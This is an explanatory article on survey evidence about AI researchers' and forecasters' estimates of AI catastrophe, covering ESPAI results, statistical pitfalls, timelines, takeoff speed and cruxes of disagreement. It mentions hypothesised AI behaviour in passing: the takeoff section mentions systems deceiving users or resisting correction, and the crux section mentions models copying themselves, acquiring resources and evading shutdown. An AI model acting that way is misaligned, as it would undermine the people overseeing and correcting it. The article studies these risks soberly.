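# Correlates of individuals' AI catastrophe estimates

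## What an AI catastrophe estimate is and how surveys collect it

An AI catastrophe estimate is the probability a person gives that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human control. People who work on AI often call it p(doom). There are no past cases from which to compute it, so it depends on what the person knows and assumes. Estimates range from almost 0% to almost 100%, even among published AI researchers. Surveys have collected them in large numbers since 2016, which lets researchers test whether they correlate with field and employer, friends and community, general pessimism, age, politics, country, and the year by which a person expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

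Most of the numbers in the news come from individuals who volunteer them. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls extinction the most likely outcome in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. In the same report, Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI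 and now leads AI science at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Even if her objection is a reason not to believe the estimates, researchers can still study them as facts about the people who give them.

These figures are closer than they look because they have different deadlines and conditions. One person could hold Hubinger's, Irving's and Williams's estimates at once. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance of regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Applying Williams's 70% to the remaining 60% gives a 42% chance of extinction within three years, which is well above Hubinger's 10%. Another 8 percentage points for all other paths and later years bring her total to Irving's 50%.

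Estimates also differ in what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a better than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. A million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe. A bad pandemic or a financial crisis would meet that definition, and humanity would survive either, so the study's percentages are not comparable with Hubinger's.

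Volunteered estimates have a further weakness because the people who offer them usually have a view they want to share. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave an estimate of at least 10%, which he finds absurdly high, in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented. Learning what a whole profession thinks requires contacting people who have not volunteered their views.

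### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey goes to authors who published at leading AI venues in the previous year. In 2022 the team contacted authors at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. The survey population is therefore people who publish technical AI research, and it excludes philosophers, policy specialists and generalist forecasters unless they also publish at these venues.

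Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that for the 2023 round her team wrote individually to everyone at the six venues whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, to avoid especially attracting worried researchers. The team paid respondents $50 and sent an announcement beforehand and many reminders afterwards. About 15% took part, and they may still differ from those who did not.

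At each stage, the survey software randomly picks which question, or which version of a question, each respondent receives. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. Random assignment keeps the survey short and lets the team compare two versions of a question fairly, but any single result comes from fewer people than the headline total.

Two kinds of question concern catastrophe. The older one asks respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) exists, and to divide their probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Every respondent gets this question and one of three versions of a more direct one. The general version asks how probable it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent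 and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version limits the cause to human inability to control advanced AI systems, and a third limits the time to the next 100 years. Wording affects the answers. In 2023 the median was 10% for the loss-of-control version and 5% for the general version, even though the loss-of-control version describes a narrower event. AI Impacts also cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people who first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, gave extinction probabilities nearly six orders of magnitude lower.

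The general ESPAI question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, and Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how respondents split their probability between the two. Some respondents wrote in the comment boxes that they had other disasters in mind. A headline that reports the ESPAI median as a "risk of extinction" therefore overstates what respondents estimated.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2023 round. AI Impacts surveyed researchers for the next round in December 2024, so their answers predate every AI system released in 2025 and 2026. It published the results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, and the team kept 1,580 after removing those it had invited by mistake.

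| | 2023 round | 2024 round |
|---|---|---|
| Month of the survey | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Invitations | about 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Respondents in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median, general question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean, general question | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share who gave 10% or more | 38% to 51%, depending on the question | 51%, three versions together |

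### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

In 2023 the mean answer to the general question was more than three times the median. The median is the middle answer when answers are ranked from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, so a few very high answers can raise it substantially. The two are equal when answers are spread evenly around a centre, but catastrophe estimates are spread unevenly because they cannot fall below zero and can rise to 100.

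An invented group of eleven researchers who answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 25, 45 and 70% reproduces both of the 2023 figures. The median is the sixth answer, 5%. The answers add up to 178, so their mean is 16.2%. The two highest answers make up almost two thirds of that total. Without the 70% answer, the mean would fall to 10.8% and the median would stay at 5%.

The real answers have the same shape. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used the raw 2023 data to compare chatbots' estimates with people's. The 1,321 answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 100%, and the middle 90% of them ranged from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the mean, was 23 percentage points, which was larger than the mean.

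"AI researchers put the risk at 5%" and "AI researchers put the risk at 16%" can both be correct reports of one survey, if the first gives the median and the second gives the mean. The median describes a typical researcher. The mean is the figure to use for a pooled probability that counts each researcher's opinion equally, but it depends heavily on a minority with high estimates.

Median probabilities for a set of outcomes can add up to less than 100% even when the outcomes cover every possibility. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers for the five long-run outcomes in the 2016 round were 20, 25, 20, 10 and 5%, which add up to 80%. The total falls short because people with strong views in one direction or another gave some outcomes much higher probabilities, and a median does not reflect how high those answers were.

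Because people tend to answer in round numbers, changes in the median over time also look larger than they are. Between 2023 and 2024 the median on the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by about two points. The median jumps to 10% once half of respondents answer 10% or more, and in 2023 between 38% and 51% already did, depending on the question. A fairly small shift among researchers near the middle would be enough to double the median. The two rounds also differ in who answered.

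### Percentages and log odds

To test whether a trait goes with high estimates, researchers must decide how to measure the distance between two estimates. On the ordinary percentage scale, 0.01% and 1% are about as far apart as 50% and 51%. Yet someone at 1% thinks catastrophe is a hundred times more likely than someone at 0.01% does, while people at 50% and 51% hardly disagree.

Log odds capture that difference. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p / (1 − p), and the log odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 10, a probability of 0.01% has log odds of about −4, 1% about −2, 50% exactly 0 and 99% about +2. The step from 0.01% to 1% is therefore about as long as the step from 1% to 50%, while 50% and 51% are less than 0.02 apart.

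By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, a piece of evidence shifts a person's log odds by the same amount wherever they start. Moving from 0.01% to 1% takes evidence about a hundred times more probable in a world headed for catastrophe than in one that is not, and moving from 1% to 50% takes evidence of about the same strength. Log odds are therefore useful for comparing how far apart two people's reasons are. Percentages are better for comparing how much harm they expect, since a rise from 30% to 60% adds far more expected deaths than a rise from 0.01% to 1%.

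A correlation can appear or vanish depending on whether a study uses raw percentages, log odds or ranks. In an invented example, four of eight people have some trait. Those without it answer 0.01, 0.01, 20 and 60%, and those with it answer 1, 1, 20 and 60%. The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and equals 0 when two things have no straight-line relation. Between the trait and the raw percentages it is 0.01, because the difference between 0.01% and 1% is tiny compared with the spread of all the answers. Between the trait and the log odds it is 0.32, which most social scientists would call moderate. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the answers, gives 0.22.

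Log odds carry a risk that percentages mostly avoid, because they depend heavily on the answers that people give least carefully. Grace writes that she would not be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% entries in ESPAI stood for tiny fractions of a percent. She adds, correctly, that this cannot change the median and barely changes the mean. It matters a great deal for log odds, though. A person who types 1% and means 0.001% is off by three units on a base-10 scale, more than the distance between 1% and 90%. An answer of exactly 0% has no log odds, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, so an analyst has to replace it with some small number, and the result depends partly on which one. Kauk faced a similar problem when he plotted the ESPAI answers on a logarithmic axis, and he drew every answer of 0.1% or less at the bottom. A correlation that holds on percentages, log odds and ranks is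 stronger evidence than one that appears only on a particular scale.

### What a correlation can mean

Even a solid correlation between a trait and an estimate doesn't show how the two are connected. Suppose 140 of the 400 engineers at an AI company answer a questionnaire about sleep and AI. Of the 100 bad sleepers, 80 put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, compared with 20 of the 40 good sleepers. This link between bad sleep and high estimates could arise in four ways.

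Perhaps the trait changes the estimate. For example, tiredness may make people more pessimistic about the future, in which case a month of good sleep would lower their estimates.

The estimate may instead affect the trait. For example, an engineer who comes to believe that her industry may end humanity could well lose sleep over it, in which case sleeping better would not change her estimate.

A third factor, called a confounder, may cause both. Suppose some of the engineers work long nights on the most advanced models. The late hours disrupt their sleep, and what they see of the models raises their estimates. Their sleep and their estimates don't affect each other, and the correlation would disappear among engineers with the same job.

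Finally, the pattern may exist only among the people who replied. Suppose the company has 100 engineers in each of four groups: worried bad sleepers, calm bad sleepers, worried good sleepers and calm good sleepers. Sleep and worry are then unrelated across the whole company. But the questionnaire is titled "Is AI keeping you awake?", and 80 of the worried bad sleepers answer it, compared with 20 from each of the other groups. That alone produces the 80 out of 100 and the 20 out of 40. This is self-selection, in which the view under study affects who ends up in the data. It can also happen through group membership, as when a club attracts people who already share its opinion.

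Several of these explanations can hold at once, and distinguishing them takes different evidence. An experiment that improved the sleep of a random half of the engineers would test whether sleep changes the estimate. Asking about working hours would reveal the confounder. Checking responses against the company's full staff list and calling a few people who ignored the questionnaire would reveal the selection. Asking the same engineers again a year later would help show whether the worry or the bad sleep came first. Asking each person only once, as in a round of ESPAI, cannot establish that order.

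## Timelines to AGI and speed of takeoff

A person's timeline is the date by which they expect AGI, usually given as the year by which they think there is a 50% chance it will exist. Takeoff speed is how fast AI then moves from roughly human level to far beyond it. Short timelines and fast takeoff both leave people less time to react, so those who expect them might also give high catastrophe estimates. However, simple arithmetic limits how much of the disagreement in these estimates timelines can explain.

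### How much timelines can explain

If only AGI could cause a catastrophe, the risk by any given date would be a product of two probabilities:

risk by the date = P(AGI by the date) × P(catastrophe by the date, given AGI by then)

Suppose Ana and Ben both put the last term, the conditional risk, at 20%, but Ana gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and Ben gives it 30%. Ana's estimate of the risk by 2100 is then 18% and Ben's is 6%, a threefold difference due entirely to their timelines.

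Anyone who shares Ben's conditional risk would give at most 20%, the estimate of a person certain of AGI by 2100, which is 3.3 times Ben's figure. For differences in timelines alone to produce a hundredfold gap, one of the two people would have to give AGI a 1% chance or less.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster, a generalist with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, gives AGI an 80% chance of existing before 2100. That is about the same as the median expert's estimate, and the median superforecaster's expected year, 2047, is slightly earlier than the expert's. In a separate project by the institute, a group of sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while a group of worried experts put it at 20%. The two projects involved different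 panels at different times, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of more than 160 times is far too large for differences in timelines to explain.

Experts disagree about the pace of progress by as large a factor as Ana and Ben do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. One quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter gave 30%.

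The product also gives a rough idea of the correlation to expect. The log of the catastrophe estimate equals the log of the AGI probability plus the log of the conditional risk. Suppose that AGI probabilities in a population run from 30% to 90% and conditional risks from 0.1% to 90%, with the logs of each spread evenly and the two independent. The correlation between the log of the AGI probability and the log of the catastrophe estimate is then 0.16. Timelines account for less than 3% of the variation in the log of the estimate, because conditional risks differ by a factor of 900 and AGI probabilities by a factor of three.

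AGI timelines affect catastrophe estimates much more when the deadline is close. Two people who both give AGI a 90% chance by 2100 may give it 60% and 2% by 2036, a thirtyfold difference. Evan Hubinger's estimate in the L.A. Times, a chance of extinction above 10% within a decade, therefore depends partly on when he expects AGI. If he put the risk of extinction given AGI at 20%, he would have to think AGI more likely than not within that decade.

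Timelines have a similar but smaller effect on estimates for distant deadlines. If most of Ben's 30% probability of AGI falls in the 2080s and 2090s, there is less time for a catastrophe to happen, so his probability of catastrophe by 2100 given AGI should be lower than Ana's even if they agree about how dangerous AGI is. If it were 15% instead of 20%, his total would be 4.5%, a quarter of Ana's.

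In 2023, ESPAI asked some respondents for the probability of an AI catastrophe within 100 years and asked others the same question without a deadline. The mean answer was 14.4% with the deadline and 16.2% without it, and both medians were 5%. Because different people answered the two versions, the difference in means could be due to chance. A 100-year deadline would be expected to lower estimates only slightly, since most researchers think HLMI will probably arrive within a century anyway.

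### Whether less time means more danger

So far Ana and Ben have had the same conditional risk. Many people think short timelines raise it. Portfolio gives the usual reason, that AGI's arrival date determines how long society, regulators and developers have to solve the safety problems. Researchers need years to learn how to make a powerful system pursue the goals its developers intended, and governments need years to write rules and train inspectors. If AGI arrives before they finish, its developers may deploy it anyway.

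This argument widens the gap between Ana and Ben. Suppose both put the conditional risk at 30% if AGI arrives before 2040 and at 10% if it arrives later. Ana puts 70% on AGI before 2040 and 20% on the following six decades, so her total is 21% plus 2%, or 23%. Ben puts 10% on the early period and 20% on the later one, so his total is 3% plus 2%, or 5%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 4.6, which is still far less than a hundred.

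One reply is that the years just before AGI matter far more than earlier ones, because safety researchers can learn more from experiments on systems that resemble AGI than from theorising about systems nobody has built. Ten extra years at the start may therefore be worth less than one at the end. On this view, the danger depends on the speed of takeoff, meaning how fast AI improves near human level.

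Delay also changes the conditions under which AGI arrives. Chips become cheaper and more plentiful every year. If developers discover the missing ideas late, they can immediately run the resulting systems on a huge stock of hardware, and progress could be more abrupt than if they had found those ideas earlier. More companies and governments may also be able to build AGI by then, which would make it harder for them to agree to be careful. Someone who finds these points convincing could hold that early AGI is no more dangerous than late AGI, or even safer.

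AI researchers are divided over whether faster or slower AI progress would be better. ESPAI asks what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, 38% chose a faster rate, 27% the current one and 35% a slower one. In 2024, 34% chose faster and 34% slower, and the share who wanted "much slower" progress had risen from 5% to 9%. These answers also reflect hopes for medicine and wealth, so a person may want faster progress and still believe that it adds to the risk. Opinion may have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, though this was a question about policy, unlike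 ESPAI's.

### Evidence on individuals

The direct test would be to correlate people's expected AGI dates with their catastrophe estimates. The data for this exist, since roughly 1,700 respondents to the 2023 ESPAI gave a date for HLMI and nearly all respondents divided their probability among the five long-run outcomes. Grace and colleagues do not publish this correlation in their comparison of groups. They compare risk answers by whether respondents work in academia or industry, where they studied, and how much they had thought about the subject, but not by how early they expect HLMI.

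The survey's regional figures provide an indirect test of whether earlier timelines raise risk estimates. Respondents who took their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Their median on the direct extinction questions was also higher, at 10% compared with 5% for respondents educated in Europe or North America. On the five-outcome question, which tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every region. This is what one would expect if earlier dates raised the total risk but not the risk conditional on HLMI. However, the extinction questions have no deadline, so expecting HLMI 11 years earlier would not be enough to double the risk, and people educated in different regions differ in many ways besides their timelines. Because respondents favour round numbers, a modest difference could also have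 moved the median from 5% to 10%.

A larger problem is that many respondents don't seem to reach their overall estimate by multiplying the probability that HLMI arrives by the risk if it does, so researchers cannot treat the estimate as the product of the two. If only HLMI could cause a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe could never exceed its probability given HLMI. In 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes given HLMI was 9%, but the mean for the general question, which does not assume HLMI, was 16.2%. Some respondents may have had in mind disasters caused by weaker AI, or a loss of human power that they would not call extremely bad. Dividing 100 points among five outcomes may also have led people to put fewer on the worst one.

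If someone did find a correlation between timelines and catastrophe estimates, it might not be because timelines affect the estimates. An impressive new model may lead a researcher to both shorten her timeline and raise her catastrophe estimate. Someone who starts to worry about AI may also spend more time with worried people and adopt their timelines.

### Comparing the survey rounds

AI Impacts has asked nearly the same questions in every round, so the change in average timelines provides a rough test of whether risk estimates rise as people expect AGI sooner. Each date in the table is the year by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance of the milestone. Full automation of labour means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

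| | 2022 round | 2023 round | 2024 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date for HLMI | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Date for full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Median catastrophe estimate, general question | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Mean catastrophe estimate, general question | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, but the median catastrophe estimate did not change. On the five-outcome question, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The argument about preparation implies that both figures should have risen. Between 2023 and 2024, the date moved only five years closer, but the median on the general question doubled.

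Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' timelines also shortened without a rise in their median risk estimate. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports that researchers expected HLMI in 45 years in the 2016 survey and in 37 years in the 2022 survey. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% both times.

This test can't show that timelines don't matter, because the expected effect is too small for it to detect. If moving the HLMI date from 2060 to 2047 raised the typical researcher's probability of HLMI by 2100 from 65% to 75%, and the risk conditional on HLMI stayed the same, an estimate of 5% would rise to 5.8%, and most people would still answer 5%. Estimates without a deadline should change even less. A large rise would have been evidence for the argument about preparation, and the lack of one in 2023 counts slightly against it.

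The 2022 figures are also imprecise. Only 149 people answered the general question that year, so the mean is uncertain by almost two percentage points either way, several times the change that followed. The survey added four venues in 2023, but this is less of a concern because Grace and colleagues found that authors from the original two held very similar views to the full sample. The rounds consist largely of different people, so nobody can tell whether those who shortened their timelines also raised their catastrophe estimates.

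Estimated dates depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked a random half of respondents for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and asked the other half for the probability of HLMI by fixed years. The 50% date was 17 years away for the first half and 34 for the second. In 2023, respondents also put the full automation of labour about 70 years later than HLMI, although the two descriptions mean almost the same thing. Their dates for 32 specific tasks also included in AI Impacts' 2022 survey moved only one year earlier on average. The 13-year jump in the HLMI date may therefore reflect a change in how people imagine a remote and loosely defined event more than a change in what they expect AI to do.

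Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and two widely publicised letters warned about AI. Such events can shorten timelines and change risk estimates without one change causing the other.

### Why a fast takeoff should raise the risk

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea behind fast takeoff, the "intelligence explosion," in 1965. If machines can do AI research, they can build better machines, which then do the research faster still. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that proposes and tests changes to itself, including changes that make it better at finding further ones. Such results alone do not show that general intelligence would accelerate without outside help.

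People who fear a fast takeoff think it would leave developers no chance to learn from mistakes. When AI improves gradually, developers can see a moderately capable system deceive its users or resist correction, and fix the fault before building a stronger one. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a few months, the first serious failure may come from a system that nobody can stop. Safety methods that worked on weaker systems would have to work on much stronger ones without a trial. A company a few months ahead of its competitors could also gain an enormous advantage, and governments would barely have begun to respond.

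The conditional risk can be split in the same way as the total risk:

conditional risk = P(fast) × risk if fast + P(slow) × risk if slow

Someone might put the risk at 30% in a fast takeoff and 5% in a slow one. If she gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance, her conditional risk is 6% plus 4%, or 10%. If she gives it an 80% chance, her conditional risk is 24% plus 1%, or 25%. Quadrupling the chance of a fast takeoff multiplies her estimate by only 2.5, and her estimate stays between 5% and 30% whatever chance she gives it.

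Beliefs about takeoff speed can explain a much larger gap between two people who both think a slow takeoff is almost harmless. If both put the risk at 50% for a fast takeoff and 0.1% for a slow one, the person who gives fast takeoff a 1% chance arrives at an overall risk of 0.6%, while the person who gives it an 80% chance arrives at 40%, about 67 times higher. The effect of beliefs about speed on people's estimates therefore depends on how safe they think a slow takeoff would be.

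### What researchers expect after HLMI

ESPAI has three questions about an intelligence explosion, and Grace and colleagues report between 280 and 300 answers to each in 2023. In one, respondents estimated how likely it is that global technological progress will speed up dramatically after HLMI. The median was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. In another, they estimated how likely it is that AI will be vastly better than humans at all professions, with medians of 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

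The remaining version presents the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years, because each improvement helps to produce the next. The median respondent put the chance that this is broadly correct between 41% and 60%, but opinions differ widely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in the 2016 round, 29% of respondents rated the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 21% gave it about even odds, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

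The medians hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, even as the date for HLMI moved 14 years closer. Researchers can apparently expect HLMI sooner without changing what they expect to happen afterwards. Because the medians were so stable, comparing survey rounds can't show whether takeoff beliefs go with catastrophe estimates.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities, who disagreed about the risks, the timelines and whether an intelligence explosion is possible at all. Twenty-five people are too few to estimate a correlation reliably.

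A better way to study speed is to ask each person for several estimates. In the ninth wave of its panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave forecasters scenarios for AI progress and asked how likely certain harms would be in each. Comparing a forecaster's answers across scenarios shows how much risk that person attributes to rapid progress. Temperament, profession and friends stay the same across scenarios, so they cannot explain the difference, whereas they could explain a difference between people. The method still measures only what forecasters believe about speed. The survey also concerns near-term progress and harms well short of extinction, such as a major AI-driven event that kills many people, which both experts and superforecasters considered more likely than not by 2050.

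### High estimates without a fast takeoff

Some people expect a gradual takeoff and are still very worried. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2018 essay that takeoff would probably be slow, with AI transforming the economy over several years before the most powerful systems exist. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This statement gives no percentage, so it cannot be compared numerically with Hubinger's.

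A slow takeoff can end badly if people give up control a little at a time. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit focused on large-scale AI risks, told the L.A. Times that as AI automates more of the economy and society, "we are handing over more and more power to it". Each step can look sensible to the company or army taking it, because competitors that delegate more to AI work faster and more cheaply. Years of warning would help only if people used them to change course, and a firm that stopped delegating would lose business to those that continued. Someone who finds this convincing may consider a slow takeoff nearly as risky as a fast one, in which case their view of takeoff speed would barely affect their catastrophe estimate.

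## Disagreement about the long run and the burden of proof

The Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk spend two months looking for the reasons. The sceptics' estimate was 0.12% and the worried experts' was 20%, a gap too large for timelines to explain. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration. In this method, opponents show they can state each other's views fairly, then agree in advance on what evidence would bring them closer together.

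### How the project worked

The project ran in April and May 2023. Its 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the institute's 2022 contest. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in the XPT barely changed each other's views in four months of discussion. Each sceptic had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and the team expected them to answer above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants.

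The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics had more to read, including Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century*, and most attended three question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Both groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates.

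Every participant estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The team defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below one trillion dollars, for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live under machine control would not count, so the question is narrower than ESPAI's.

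| Estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but the debate seems to have caused little of the change. Three of the six cited government and public attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one shifted some probability from extinction to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

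The medians do not show how widely the sceptics differed. Their highest final estimate was 20,000 times their lowest. The most worried sceptic gave an estimate of 2%, close to the 2.4% given by the least worried member of the concerned group.

Part of the gap comes from the strict definition, because many sceptics think killing the last survivors would be very hard. But when the team asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still far apart, at 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the other group.

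Opponents often come out of such projects without changing their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in an adversarial collaboration reported that they or their opponent had changed beliefs. Another 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the institute's participants mostly exchanged arguments.

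### How the study scored a crux

An event makes a good crux if it is reasonably likely and would change someone's estimate a lot. Suppose Mira, who is concerned, puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She gives some event a 25% chance of happening by 2030, and her estimate would rise to 32% if it happened and fall to 16% if it didn't. Tom, a sceptic at 0.12%, gives the same event a 10% chance, and his estimate would rise to 0.3% if it happened and fall to 0.1% if it didn't.

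Both sets of numbers are consistent, because a person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is:

Mira: 0.25 × 32% + 0.75 × 16% = 20%

Tom: 0.10 × 0.3% + 0.90 × 0.1% = 0.12%

The study's first score, the value of information, is the amount by which a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty. It uses a standard measure of uncertainty about an event of probability p:

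H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

H measures a person's uncertainty. It is zero for someone who is certain and highest at an estimate of 50%. The score is today's H minus the average H after the answer. Dividing the score by today's H gives the share of the person's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average, which is 2.8% for Mira and 1.2% for Tom.

The second score, the value of discrimination, is the amount by which the answer would reduce the disagreement between two people.

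| | Mira | Tom | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 |
| The event happens | 32% | 0.3% | 31.7 | 107 |
| It doesn't happen | 16% | 0.1% | 15.9 | 160 |

Mira's estimate is more than a hundred times Tom's whether or not the event happens. The study takes the geometric mean of their odds for the event, which gives a probability of 16%. Weighting the two possible gaps between their estimates by this probability gives an expected gap of 18.4 points, about 7% less than today's gap.

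The expected gap shrinks only because Mira thinks the event is more likely than Tom does. If both gave it a 25% chance, each person's average future estimate would equal their current one, and the average gap in percentage points would stay the same. A crux therefore narrows the expected gap when people disagree about how likely a warning sign is. At the pooled probability, the sign Mira half expects will probably not appear, and her estimate will then fall.

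### What the real cruxes explained

The team and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of another four. All but one of the questions resolve by 2030.

The strongest question asks whether METR, an organisation then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with Blake, a sceptic at 0.20%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%. A positive finding would move Blake to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%. Without one, Blake would move to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%. Weighting the two gaps as in Mira and Tom's case cuts the difference by about one percentage point. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure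 disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at 5.35%.

Pairing each concerned participant with each sceptic gives 121 pairs. For 49 of them, a version of the METR question was the best available crux. The table gives each group's median probability that an event will happen and the expected change in disagreement for the median pair.

| Event | Concerned | Sceptics | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
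| METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 5.4% narrower |
| A robot assembles a complex model car from instructions | 20% | 5% | 2.8% narrower |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.1% narrower |
| The computing needed for top performance in a major AI field falls a hundredfold in a month | 15% | 2% | 1.4% narrower |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030 | 30% | 5% | 0.6% narrower |
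| World output grows by more than 15% in a year before 2070 | 43% | 2% | 5.3% wider |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 10.3% wider |

The answer to the question about alignment researchers could widen the gap between the two groups. If the researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group's median estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. Both groups expect the researchers not to halve their estimates, in which case the concerned group's estimates would rise and the sceptics' would stay the same.

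On questions resolving by 2030, each group would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treat such a change as a sign that persuasive new evidence has appeared. Both groups gave less weight to a change of mind among the other side's experts.

A single 5% reduction is small, but low estimates limit how large the reductions can be. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% accounts for the whole 0.1%. The team also didn't ask how participants would react if several events happened together. Ten unrelated cruxes that each removed 5% of the remaining disagreement would together remove about 40% of the original disagreement. Real cruxes overlap, though, since an AI that can copy itself is probably also good at other things.

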